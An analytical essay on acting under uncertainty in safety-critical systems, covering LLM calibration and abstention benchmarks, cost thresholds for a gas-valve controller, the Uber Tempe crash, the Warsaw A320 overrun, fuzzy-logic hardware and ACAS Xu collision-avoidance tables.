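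Users can instead ask the model how confident it is. The model generates a reply of "90 percent" as it does any other text, and an engineer has to check that figure against results, as with the camera's score. The standard prompt for HLE-Diamond, a test of 1,000 difficult academic questions, asks for a confidence score with every answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, uses that prompt, but its headline result measures how many answers are right.

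Another check is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Like an ensemble, this misses errors that the model makes every time. A related test from Artificial Analysis moves or rewords the options in a question, or negates the question, to see whether the model's decision stays the same. If the decision changes, a confidence score for the original version means little.

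The company's best-known results on confidence concern abstention, or declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. The models have no search tools, and they are told that abstaining is better than being wrong and that they should answer only if confident. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect.

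The test's "hallucination rate" is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to answer correctly. Correct answers do not enter the formula, so the rate does not measure how often the model's answers are wrong overall. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The model declined or gave a partial answer on the other 41 percent of the questions it missed. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a rate of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

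The overall picture also depends on how many questions each model gets right. Artificial Analysis publishes a net score too, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its figures for accuracy, net score and hallucination rate, including those in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, make it possible to work out roughly what each model did on every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
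|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5, but it gives wrong answers less often because there are fewer questions it can't answer. GPT-6.2 Astra is second to Fable in accuracy, so it scored between 65 and 79 percent. It therefore gave wrong answers to between 12 and 21 percent of all the questions, compared with 2 percent for Argon. The last column of the table is the most useful for someone who acts on an answer without checking it.

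The hallucination rate is also a poor measure of calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has a 60 percent chance of being right on each of 100 questions. If it answers them all, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong on average. Its hallucination rate is then 100 percent, because it answered every question it failed to get right instead of declining. If it declines all 100, the rate is zero. The model is equally well calibrated in both cases and differs only in its willingness to answer. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has one of the lowest rates on the list, at 8 percent.

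Developers can change this willingness. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had reduced the rate from 92 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. The effort setting may also matter, since Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4 percent at medium effort and 11 percent at high effort. Net scores have also risen sharply. The best of 36 models scored 4.8 on the original test, and Jackson and colleagues noted that a model that declined every question would have come fourth with a score of 0. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on the revised version.

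Distribution shift affects these figures as it affects the camera's. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with one of 3,000 questions, dropping those that had become too easy and correcting or adding others. Argon's rate fell from 15 percent on the old set to 4 percent on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51 to 50 percent. The company warns that scores on the two sets are not directly comparable. A plant operator's questions about valves and gas limits would be a third set with its own rates, and a model with search tools might behave differently.

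Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports net scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra on the old question set. Per 100 questions, Astra gave 13 more right answers than Argon, but also about 11 more wrong ones. A wrong answer cancels a right one in the net score, which may be fair for a quiz. But a technician who asks how much methane is safe to work in could lose far more from a wrong answer than from no answer.

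## Turning a graded answer into an action

If the boiler-room controller closes the gas valve when there is no leak, the building goes cold for an hour, but if it leaves the valve open during a leak, people may die. The designer therefore has to decide how many needless shut-offs to accept to avoid one missed leak. That ratio determines how probable a leak must be before the controller closes the valve.

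### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability of a leak, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Leaving the valve open costs pM on average, and closing it costs (1 − p)F. Closing is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a miss is 1,999 times as bad as a false alarm, the valve should close when the probability of a leak exceeds 1 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0005. When both sensors are silent and the controller treats them as independent, it calculates a probability of 0.00011 and leaves the valve open. If the sensors share a sampling line and always agree, the correct probability is 0.00106, so the valve should close. This error reverses the action, although it barely changed the average scores in the 1980s experiments.

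One silent sensor also gives a leak probability of 0.00106, so a controller with a single sensor would never open the valve. Its evidence is too weak to justify running the boiler at these costs. Two independent sensors are enough to open the valve when both are silent, but an alarm from either raises the probability to at least 0.019 and closes it. When there is no leak, an alarm still occurs on almost one check in ten. At one check an hour, the building would lose its heating more than twice a day. The remedy is better sensors, since raising the threshold would mean missing more leaks.

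Someone has to choose the ratio of the cost of a missed leak to the cost of a needless shut-off. If a needless shut-off costs £500, a ratio of 1,999 puts the cost of a missed leak at about £1 million. That figure might be reasonable if few missed leaks ignite, but not if most of them kill someone. Any threshold implies a ratio, even if the designer picked it by feel. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad, and a threshold of 0.9 only if a needless shut-off is nine times worse than a missed leak.

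The derivation assumes that correct actions cause no loss and that closing the valve in time prevents all the harm. p must also be a probability, because the derivation multiplies each loss by how often it will occur.

A fuzzy degree can't replace p. If the sensors show for certain that there is a small leak, its membership in "serious leak" might be 0.1 while the probability of a leak is 1. The membership could still help the designer estimate M, since a more serious leak does more damage.

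A certainty factor fails in a more dangerous way. When both cables are loose there is no evidence, so the factor is 0, which is below any threshold, and the valve stays open. But leaks occur in 1 percent of checks, so the probability of a leak is still 0.01, twenty times the level at which the valve should close. Belief functions give a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 here, and the threshold lies between them. A cautious designer compares the plausibility with the threshold, so the valve closes whenever the evidence is poor. A network's confidence score can be used as p only if it is calibrated near the threshold. Calibration is hard to check at 0.0005, because an engineer should expect only five leaks in 10,000 cases with that score.

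### Near the boundary

Errors far from the threshold don't change the action. The valve closes whether two alarms mean a probability of 0.766 or 0.997. Close to the threshold, a tiny error can reverse the action, but the two actions have almost the same expected loss. At a true probability of 0.00051, wrongly leaving the valve open adds an expected loss of only 0.02 times that of a needless shut-off, compared with 1.12 times at 0.00106.

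Small errors cause more trouble when the controller decides repeatedly. Suppose the sensors give graded readings, and noise moves the calculated probability back and forth across the 0.0005 threshold, between 0.0004 and 0.0006. The valve will open and close every few seconds. The usual fix is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for closing and reopening. The controller might close the valve above 0.0005 and reopen it only below 0.0002. The boiler then stays off longer than the cost formula recommends. If the designer instead set the reopening level at 0.0005 and the closing level at 0.001, the repeated switching would also stop, but the valve would stay open as the probability rose from 0.0005 to 0.001, when the formula recommends closing it.

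A persistence check makes the controller wait until a reading has lasted before it acts. Without a leak, a single sensor gives a false alarm about once in 20 checks. If the controller waits for three alarms in a row, and the readings are independent, that falls to about once in 8,400 checks. However, the average wait to detect a real leak rises from 1.1 checks to 3.7. The persistence check also doesn't reliably prevent false alarms caused by an open tin of paint, because the vapour affects every reading in the same way.

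The controller can also abstain and call a technician. Suppose a call costs 30 percent as much as a needless shut-off and the technician always determines whether there is a leak. Calling is then the cheapest action for any leak probability between 0.00015 and 0.7. But gas can ignite before the technician arrives, so the value of handing the decision to a person depends on whether they have time to act. If a leak has a 1 percent chance of igniting during the wait, at the full cost of a missed leak, the upper limit falls from 0.7 to about 0.03.

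### When doing nothing is safe

Closing the valve is a safe default because a cold boiler harms nobody, at least for a few hours. The controller can fall back on it whenever the evidence is poor or contradictory. Arizona's rules for driverless cars require a similar fallback, called a "minimal risk condition", which is a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop, that the car reaches if its driving system fails. Stopping is much less safe in the fast lane of a motorway than in a car park.

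Some decisions have no safe default. Ground spoilers are panels on top of an aircraft's wings that destroy lift after landing, so that the weight settles on the wheels and the brakes can grip. The aircraft may run off the end of the runway if they fail to open after landing, but it drops if they open in the air. Airbus describes a landing in which an aircraft bounced and the spoilers extended during the bounce because the pilot pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The aircraft hit the runway nose first, hard enough to break off its nose wheels. Because the correct spoiler position changes at touchdown, designers can't deal with doubt about whether the aircraft has landed by choosing one position in advance.

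### Buridan's principle

A device may also fail to choose in time. Lamport (1984) argued in *Buridan's Principle* that, as a matter of physics, no device can guarantee a discrete choice within a fixed time if the choice is based on an input with a continuous range of values. The title refers to a problem named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, in which an ass starves midway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

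Lamport's example is a driver who stops at a railway crossing and must either go ahead of the train or wait. A driver who arrived early enough is on the far side of the track when the train reaches the crossing, and one who arrived late is still on the near side. If the car's position at that moment varies continuously with its arrival time, some arrival time in between puts the car in the middle of the track. Since the track has some width, a range of arrival times puts the car on it. In practice the driver would hesitate, starting to cross, braking and then accelerating again.

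Telling the driver to stop whenever the decision is unclear doesn't solve the problem, because deciding whether it is unclear is another discrete choice based on the same continuous input. Random noise prevents anyone from causing the deadlock on purpose, but the deadlock can still happen by accident. Vibration will knock a ball off a knife edge, but it is equally likely to nudge a falling ball back towards the balance point.

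The argument assumes continuity, meaning that a small enough change in the starting conditions changes the state at any later time only slightly. Lamport notes that continuity follows mathematically for systems governed by well-behaved differential equations. Quantum mechanics was a less clear case, but he analysed a device that reads an electron's spin and found that it still had some chance of an indecisive result.

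The other conditions suggest ways out. A designer can remove the deadline. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can slow down in proportion to the danger of hitting it, stop if necessary, and take as long as needed to choose left or right. Two aircraft on a collision course can't stop, and Lamport proves that if they must keep flying, some starting positions lead to a collision, even though they can climb or dive as well as turn and so don't face a discrete choice. The designer can instead remove the choice, for instance by having drivers always wait for the train, but drivers won't accept this if the wait is an hour. Or the designer can allow intermediate actions, which works only when those actions are safe. Averaging left and right, for example, steers the driver into the tree.

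Computer engineers encountered the principle in the arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two signals came first or whether a signal has arrived yet. If the signal changes at the instant the circuit reads it, the output can hover at 2.5 volts, halfway between 0 volts, which represents a zero, and 5 volts, which represents a one. Some of the circuits that receive this output then treat it as a zero and others as a one. Lamport thinks some early computers probably failed once or twice a week for this reason, before their designers recognised the problem.

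Engineers now make the risk negligible by waiting slightly longer. The chance that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time. If it falls tenfold every nanosecond, ten extra nanoseconds reduce it by a factor of ten billion. A computer can therefore wait a few instructions before acting on an interrupt signal. Kahan, in the interview with Woehr, suggested that a robot car might freeze at a junction once in a millennium. Lamport wrote that nobody knows whether this happens to human drivers once in an eon or once a year.

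In a digital controller, this danger mostly arises where the sensor's voltage becomes a number. After that, comparing 0.00049 with 0.0005 takes a fixed time and always gives an answer. The more common danger is that the controller answers promptly, then reverses its answer a moment later, using up the available time.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its automated driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system did in that time. The last column of this table gives the steady braking that would have stopped the car before it reached her, calculated from the recorded speeds and distances.

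| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 46 |

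Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the label switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object". Each switch did more damage than a wrong label alone would have. The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal assigned by label, but it stopped using the earlier positions whenever the label changed. It then assumed that an unknown object was standing still, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. The woman's successive positions would have shown her moving sideways towards the car's path, however she was labelled. The system never labelled her a pedestrian. That label alone would not have made it expect her to cross away from a crosswalk, although it could predict such a crossing if it tracked a pedestrian steadily.

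The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping in time required harder braking than the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed. Uber's design then called for one second of "action suppression", in which the system held back its braking while it verified the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It had some reason to worry about other traffic, since according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, another vehicle rear-ended a test car in 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. The report doesn't say how many of these followed sudden braking.

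The system did not alert the operator when the one-second period began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, because the design ruled out hard braking when it could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The operator had been looking down at a phone. She looked up about a second before impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. The software's way of abstaining was to hand the decision to the operator, and the design did this when she had almost no time to act.

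Most of the lost time went on changes of label rather than on the one second when braking was suppressed. Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. On a rough calculation, if the car had started braking within that limit 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit at over 30 mph. Moderate braking from 3.9 seconds before impact would have been enough to stop.

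After the crash, Uber kept each object's history when its label changed, removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the limit on braking build-up to 20 m/s² per second. In Uber's simulation with the crash data, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. But the new tests ran at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so they are weak evidence of how the software would perform on a 45 mph road.

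### Warsaw, 1993

The Tempe software kept changing its mind about an uncertain fact. An Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 had the opposite kind of rule. Its designers had replaced the uncertain fact "the aircraft has landed" with exact conditions that were either met or not. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) sets them out:

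- The ground spoilers open if the shock absorbers on both main landing-gear legs are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both legs are turning faster than 72 knots.
- The engines' reverse thrust works only if both shock absorbers are compressed.
- The wheel brakes depend on wheel speed and not on weight.

The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change of wind, and flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal. They landed in heavy rain with a strong tailwind, banking to the right against what they took to be a crosswind. The right leg touched the runway 770 m from its start, and the nose wheel followed three seconds later. The left leg was not firmly down until nine seconds after the first contact, another 755 m along the 2,800 m runway. The spoilers and reverse thrust started to work only then, and the wheel brakes about four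 seconds later. The crew could not override the activation conditions. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment and caught fire. One pilot and one of the 64 passengers died.

The spoiler rule needed only one of two signs of landing, but one cause could make both fail, as with the two gas sensors on one sampling line. The high airspeed kept the wings generating lift, so little weight reached the wheels. The first contact compressed the right shock absorber far enough to register, but the left one did not compress for another nine seconds. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, argues that the light load, worn tyres and flooded runway also made the tyres aquaplane, or slide on a film of water, so they didn't spin up and the second sign was missing too.

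Harper argued that the logic was not at fault, because the system should wait until the weight rests evenly on the wheels. If the brakes act before then, the aircraft may swerve off the side of the runway, which at high speed is as bad as running off the end. The crew could also have taken off again. On this view, the accident shows how an outside disturbance can lead to an accident even when the system works correctly. Harper mainly blamed air traffic control for giving the crew the wrong wind information.

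Part of this is right. Braking systems that act too early are dangerous, as the bounced landing shows, and the Main Commission found that going around was "justified and still feasible". But Harper, who admitted to working partly from memory, treated the wheel brakes as depending on even weight, when they depended on the wheels spinning. The danger of uneven braking is also a weaker reason for keeping the spoilers shut, since spoilers press the aircraft onto its wheels. The controllers' wind figures were out of date, but the cockpit displays showed the tailwind. The commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes and listed the design of the braking systems as a further influence.

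Leyman's calculations imply that uneven weight explains only part of the delay. He had been responsible for A320 landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, according to University of Bielefeld's *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*. He estimates that the wheels carried 9.3 tonnes at 149 knots, about the speed when the nose wheel touched. Compressing both shock absorbers takes 12.6 tonnes, so even a level landing would have delayed the spoilers by about four seconds.

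Leyman also calculated where the aircraft would have stopped under a different braking rule. Under the actual rule, it would have stopped 3,160 m from the start of the runway if the embankment had not been there. He writes that the distance would have fallen to 2,510 m if one main leg and the nose leg had been enough to trigger braking, as on the larger A330, but in his table that figure also assumes no aquaplaning. Removing only the delay gives 2,745 m, just 55 m short of the runway's end.

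Harper's defence therefore fails on the most important point, because a different rule would probably have prevented the overrun. But the rule wasn't necessarily the only cause. Leyman calculates that the aircraft would also have stopped in time at the highest speed and tailwind that Lufthansa allowed, and he thinks it unhelpful to single out one cause. He does criticise the margin for gusts. The rule worked up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed, and Lufthansa's manual let pilots add 20, which left 3 knots in weather where the wind might reach 30.

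This was a systematic failure, because the equipment did what its designers had specified. An exact rule is easier to test than a probability, but the test can only show that the spoilers open when both legs carry 6,300 kg, not whether that load is a good sign of having landed. Here, that depended on speed and rain. The aircraft also measured its height above the ground by radio, and the recorded height stayed between 0 and 2 feet for the whole nine seconds. Such a reading can't rule out a shallow bounce, but it is stronger evidence of landing the longer it lasts.

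The manufacturer eventually made the action less abrupt. GSAC's *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996), an order from the French airworthiness authorities, required A320s and A321s to have a new spoiler function that reduced the possible delay in braking. As Leyman understood it from informal contacts, the new logic removes some of the lift as soon as the aircraft touches down but leaves enough for the crew to take off again. A partial response does less harm if the aircraft has only bounced, so the system can act on weaker evidence. It also improves the evidence, because reducing lift puts more weight on the wheels.

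Other yes-or-no conditions remained. A later notice from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, warns pilots of all A320-family aircraft that if a thrust lever is above idle at touchdown, the spoilers will not extend, so the automatic brakes will not work either.

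## Why moving the inference into hardware leaves the hazard in place

An inference can run as software on an ordinary processor, on a dedicated chip or in an analogue circuit. A designer can also compute the answers in advance and store them in a lookup table. Designers switch between these options to gain speed or save memory, and sometimes because they trust hardware more than software. Switching can make a controller faster or less likely to break, but it doesn't correct a wrong rule.

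### The same-function argument

A controller computes a function that gives one action for each possible input. If two implementations compute the same function, they choose the same action for every input. If that action is unsafe in the situation that produced the input, it is unsafe whichever implementation chose it, so the two implementations act unsafely on exactly the same inputs.

For this to hold, x must include everything the controller remembers, such as earlier readings. The action must include its timing, since full braking a second late is a different action from full braking now. Both implementations must also work, because a chip with a burnt-out transistor no longer computes f.

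The fuzzy braking controller commands only 5.5 m/s² when a car travelling at 25 m/s is 40 m from an obstacle, and the car hits the obstacle at 8.5 m/s. A lookup table with an entry for every whole metre and every whole metre per second would give the same command. Its entries for the next 3 m would be no higher than 5.9 m/s², and after that even full braking is too late to prevent the collision. A digital chip that stores numbers in 8 bits (256 levels) would change the commands by a few hundredths of a m/s² at most. The car hits the obstacle with all three implementations because the designer gave them the same membership functions and rules.

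### The fuzzy chips of the 1990s

*Fuzzy Logic Enters the Mainstream* (Koball, 1992) surveys the chips that several companies built for fuzzy control. Togai InfraLogic brought the first digital one, the FC110, to market in 1989. Togai claimed that the chip evaluated 100,000 rules a second, more than ten times the speed of equivalent software on a 386 processor with the same clock rate. American NeuroLogix claimed 30 million rules a second for its NLX230, which cost about $10. Koball warned that such figures can mislead, because they depend on how complex the rules are.

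At Togai's rate, evaluating the four braking rules takes 40 microseconds, during which a car at 25 m/s moves 1 mm. With software ten times slower, the car would move 1 cm. The chip therefore saves about 9 mm, which is too little to help a car that needs several more metres to stop.

Takeshi Yamakawa, who gave the pendulum demonstration that Zadeh cited, designed analogue chips that represented degrees of membership as voltages. According to Design of VLSI Systems' *Fuzzy Logic Systems*, his rule chip had about 600 transistors and 800 resistors and evaluated a rule in about a microsecond. A second chip turned the results into a command in about five microseconds. Omron combined the two in a machine that did the whole calculation in about 15 microseconds. Elkan overlooked this work when he said, in Scientific American's *What is 'fuzzy logic'?*, that fuzzy processors were digital at the lowest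 level and that analogue prototypes simulated neurons instead.

An analogue chip can process a sensor's voltage without first converting it to a number. But its results shift with the supply voltage, and resistors built into a chip are inaccurate. *Design of VLSI Systems* therefore recommends analogue circuits for tasks that do not need high accuracy.

The NLX230 was fast partly because it used only the strongest rule that fired, whereas most fuzzy controllers combine all the rules that fire. Suppose an engineer loaded the four braking rules into it with their membership functions unchanged. For a car travelling at 25 m/s, just under 40 m from the obstacle, the chip would order full braking until the speed fell below 10 m/s. "Near and slow" would then become the strongest rule, braking would drop to 3 m/s², and the car would hit the obstacle at 7.5 m/s.

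That is slightly better than the original controller, but the chip does worse if the sensors detect the obstacle at 60 m. At that distance, the original controller stops the car about 20 cm short of the obstacle. The chip brakes at only 3 m/s² for the first 20 m because "far and fast" is the strongest rule. The car then hits the obstacle at 3.4 m/s. An engineer who had tested only the software would have wrongly approved this case.

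Dedicated chips never made up much of the market. Koball reported estimates that software already accounted for more than 90 percent of fuzzy applications in 1992.

### What a new medium can change

A new medium can change the rate of random hardware failures, since a chip with fewer parts has fewer that can wear out. It can also change how fast the calculation runs and how much that speed varies, which matters when a late answer is dangerous.

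Moving the inference into hardware also changes the tools used to build it. A compiler translates software for the processor, while other programs lay out a chip or fill in a table. Any of these tools may contain a mistake that alters the function, so engineers have to check the finished product as well as the rules.

Moving the inference into hardware can make a system easier or harder to inspect. A person can read four braking rules much more easily than a table of 4,000 numbers, although a program can check either against the braking needed to stop in time.

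Moving the inference into hardware does not correct an error in the inference itself. The boiler-room controller calculates a leak probability of 0.00011 when both sensors are silent, because it treats them as independent although they share a sampling line. A chip that multiplies the same likelihood ratios gets the same result and leaves the valve open. If the designer set the threshold for closing the valve too high, the chip will apply that threshold faster and more reliably.

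### What a SIL for the hardware covers

A note in the draft third edition of IEC 61508-1 that BSI posted for comment says that the concept of a safety integrity level (SIL) can be applied to hardware that runs algorithms of class I, II or III. The standard's scope excludes class III, so a class III algorithm could run on hardware assessed against a SIL while the algorithm itself remained outside the standard.

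According to another note, the standard does not assign a final SIL to part of a safety function. The safety function here is "stop the car before it reaches the obstacle", which depends on the sensors, the rules and the brakes as well as the chip. A supplier can show that the chip is suitable for use in a SIL 3 function, but that doesn't make the whole function SIL 3.

The lowest failure rate that the draft standard allows anyone to claim for a single system in continuous use is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Suppose a chip achieves that rate, and once in 10,000 hours of driving the car is travelling at 25 m/s when it comes upon an obstacle 40 m ahead. The car will then crash once in 10,000 hours, 100,000 times as often as the chip fails. According to the introduction in the Slovenian standards institute's copy of the draft, the probability of systematic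 failures cannot in general be quantified, so the standard relies on requirements for avoiding and controlling the faults that cause them. For the braking controller, those requirements would have to expose the bad rules before anyone built the chip.

The note on hardware could still change. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists the new edition as still in development, with voting closed on 13 November 2026. The accompanying summary confirms that the edition clarifies how its scope applies to artificial intelligence, but doesn't reproduce the note.

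### Does hardwiring force a simpler function?

Some engineers would instead defend hardware on the grounds that hardwired logic is hard to extend, so its designers have to choose a simpler function that people can understand and test. On this view, the same-function argument is correct but irrelevant, because in practice hardware and software would not compute the same function.

Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield give this view some support in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (1998), a report for a study group advising Britain's nuclear regulators. They observe that when a computer replaces conventional hardware, designers commonly use its flexibility to add functions, sometimes too many. They also say that people must assume even surprisingly small programs contain design faults.

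We can test the argument with a simpler braking rule. At full braking the car needs v² ÷ 16 metres to stop, so a circuit could brake at 8 m/s² whenever the distance left exceeds this by less than 1 m. At 25 m/s with 40 m left, the stopping distance is 39.1 m, so the circuit brakes at once and the car stops in time. But one line of software could apply the same rule and stop the car too, so the improvement comes from the new function rather than the circuit. On a wet road, where the tyres can't deliver 8 m/s², both versions would fail.

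Hardwiring has the advantage of making it harder to add features later, but only if the hardware's capacity is limited. The NLX230 could store 64 rules, while modern programmable chips can hold functions far too large for anyone to read. Littlewood and colleagues recommend avoiding unnecessary complexity and isolating the most critical requirements from the rest, which software designers can do too. They also point out that computers make better monitoring possible, so insisting on simple hardware can make a system somewhat less safe.

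### Errors that the move can add

A change of medium often changes the function slightly, and the new errors may be dangerous even if the original was safe.

Lookup tables have gaps between their entries. If an engineer fills the gaps by interpolation, a steering table can average a "left" entry and a "right" entry and send the car straight into a tree, even though every stored command is safe. Using the nearest entry would avoid this, but it can cause other errors. For example, a table of the braking needed to stop might have entries for every 5 m/s of speed and every 10 m of stopping distance. For a car travelling at 22 m/s with 31 m to stop, the nearest entry is 20 m/s and 30 m, which gives 6.7 m/s² when the car needs 7.8 m/s².

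Reduced precision can round small probabilities to 0. If an 8-bit chip divides the range from 0 to 1 into 255 equal steps, each step is about 0.004. The boiler room's threshold of 0.0005 then rounds to 0, and so does the correct leak probability of 0.00106 for two silent sensors on a shared line. The valve should close, but it stays open because the rounded probability does not exceed the rounded threshold. Storing the logarithm of the odds solves this. Eight bits spread over the range from −12 to 12 give steps of about 10 percent in the odds, which is precise enough to tell 0.00106 from 0.0005.

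Hardware may also lead designers to choose different operators. Design of VLSI Systems notes that designers choose how to combine fuzzy rules mainly according to how they will implement them, and that minimum and maximum are the easiest to build. In the braking controller, replacing multiplication with the minimum can weaken the braking.

Large language models can give different answers to the same input on the same server. One cause is random sampling, in which the program draws each token at random according to its score. The answers can also differ when the program always takes the highest-scoring token, because computers round each intermediate result, so the order of addition affects the total.

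For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to choose between the tokens "close" and "open":

| Token | Sum | Exact total | Added from left to right | Small numbers added first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "close" | 10.0 + 0.04 + 0.04 | 10.08 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| "open" | 10.1 − 0.04 − 0.04 | 10.02 | 10.1 | 10.0 |

The first order of addition selects "open" and the second selects "close". Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and some programs divide up the additions differently depending on the batch size. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The difference in scores is usually tiny and changes which token is selected only when two tokens have almost equal scores, but once one token differs, the rest of the answer may too.

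This complicates testing, because a model that gave a safe answer on a quiet test server might give a different one on a busy server. Engineers can make the answers repeatable by writing the program so that it always adds numbers in the same order, which usually makes it slower, but any wrong answers will then repeat too.

### ACAS Xu: a table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal logic gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice depends on the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers calculated the expected penalty for each advisory in advance and stored the results in five tables, one for each previous advisory. In operation, the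 system looks up the situation and picks the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

Each ACAS Xu lookup table covers nearly 90 million situations and takes up 944 MB, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026). The five tables together need about 4.7 GB. A recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

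In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) proposed replacing the tables with small neural networks that approximate the costs. The widely studied version has 45 networks and needs only about 3 MB, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). In Julian and colleagues' simulations, the networks performed as well as the original table and ran about as fast.

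But the networks don't reproduce the tables exactly, and they differ most when the table orders a turn, which is when the advice matters most. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables 92 to 99 percent of the time when the table gave "clear of conflict", but only 57 to 70 percent of the time when it ordered a turn. Most situations need no turn, so an overall average would hide this gap. Some of the gap may arise because the networks come from an early prototype and the tables may be a later version. A disagreement also doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, since a weak left turn may work as well as a strong one.

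### What the proofs covered

The networks became a standard test for programs that prove facts about neural networks. Reluplex, one of the first such programs, checked ten properties that specify what the networks should advise in certain situations, but Boniol and colleagues note that it checked them on only some of the 45 networks. When they tested the same ten on the complete tables, six held wherever they applied and four failed on at least one table. For each failure, their method found a specific situation that violated the property, and they confirmed it in the original table.

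A proof about a network therefore doesn't carry over to the table that the network approximates. The failures may mean that the tables give bad advice in some situations, or that the properties described good advice poorly. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the table or the list of properties should define correct behaviour.

All ten properties concern a single decision, but avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole series. They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid and worked backwards from collisions to see which earlier situations could lead to them. They found the networks unsafe even when they assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that obeyed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight. Their result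 covers only the compressed system, so it doesn't show whether the original table would have prevented the same collisions.

### Exact copies and their limits

Two groups have since tried to save memory without changing any of the stored advisories. Christensen and colleagues combined networks with a small correction table in a design called a Safety Net. They ran the networks on every point of the grid and stored the right advisory in the table wherever a network got it wrong. In use, the system checks the correction table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry.

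Christensen and colleagues tested the idea on simplified public versions of the collision-avoidance logic. The horizontal version shrank to 4.76 MiB, and its networks matched the table at 99.65 percent of points. The vertical version needed 222.83 MiB, almost all of it for corrections. They describe the result as 100 percent correct on the grid, but "correct" here means that it matches the table, so the Safety Net is built to reproduce any dangerous advisory the table gives.

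Boniol and colleagues used binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about the digits of the input, with identical branches merged. The diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table. Part of the saving comes from leaving out the costs, but a table of advisories alone would still take about 94 MB. Without the costs, the diagrams can't handle several intruders at once, because the full system does that by comparing costs across all the intruders.

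The researchers converted the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and put the largest diagram on a programmable chip. The average lookup took 0.45 microseconds on a desktop computer and 1.4 on the chip, but the slowest lookup fell from 2,640 microseconds to 2.2. This made the timing much more predictable, although ACAS Xu updates its advice only about once a second. The advisories stayed the same, so every property that failed on a table also fails on the diagram made from it.

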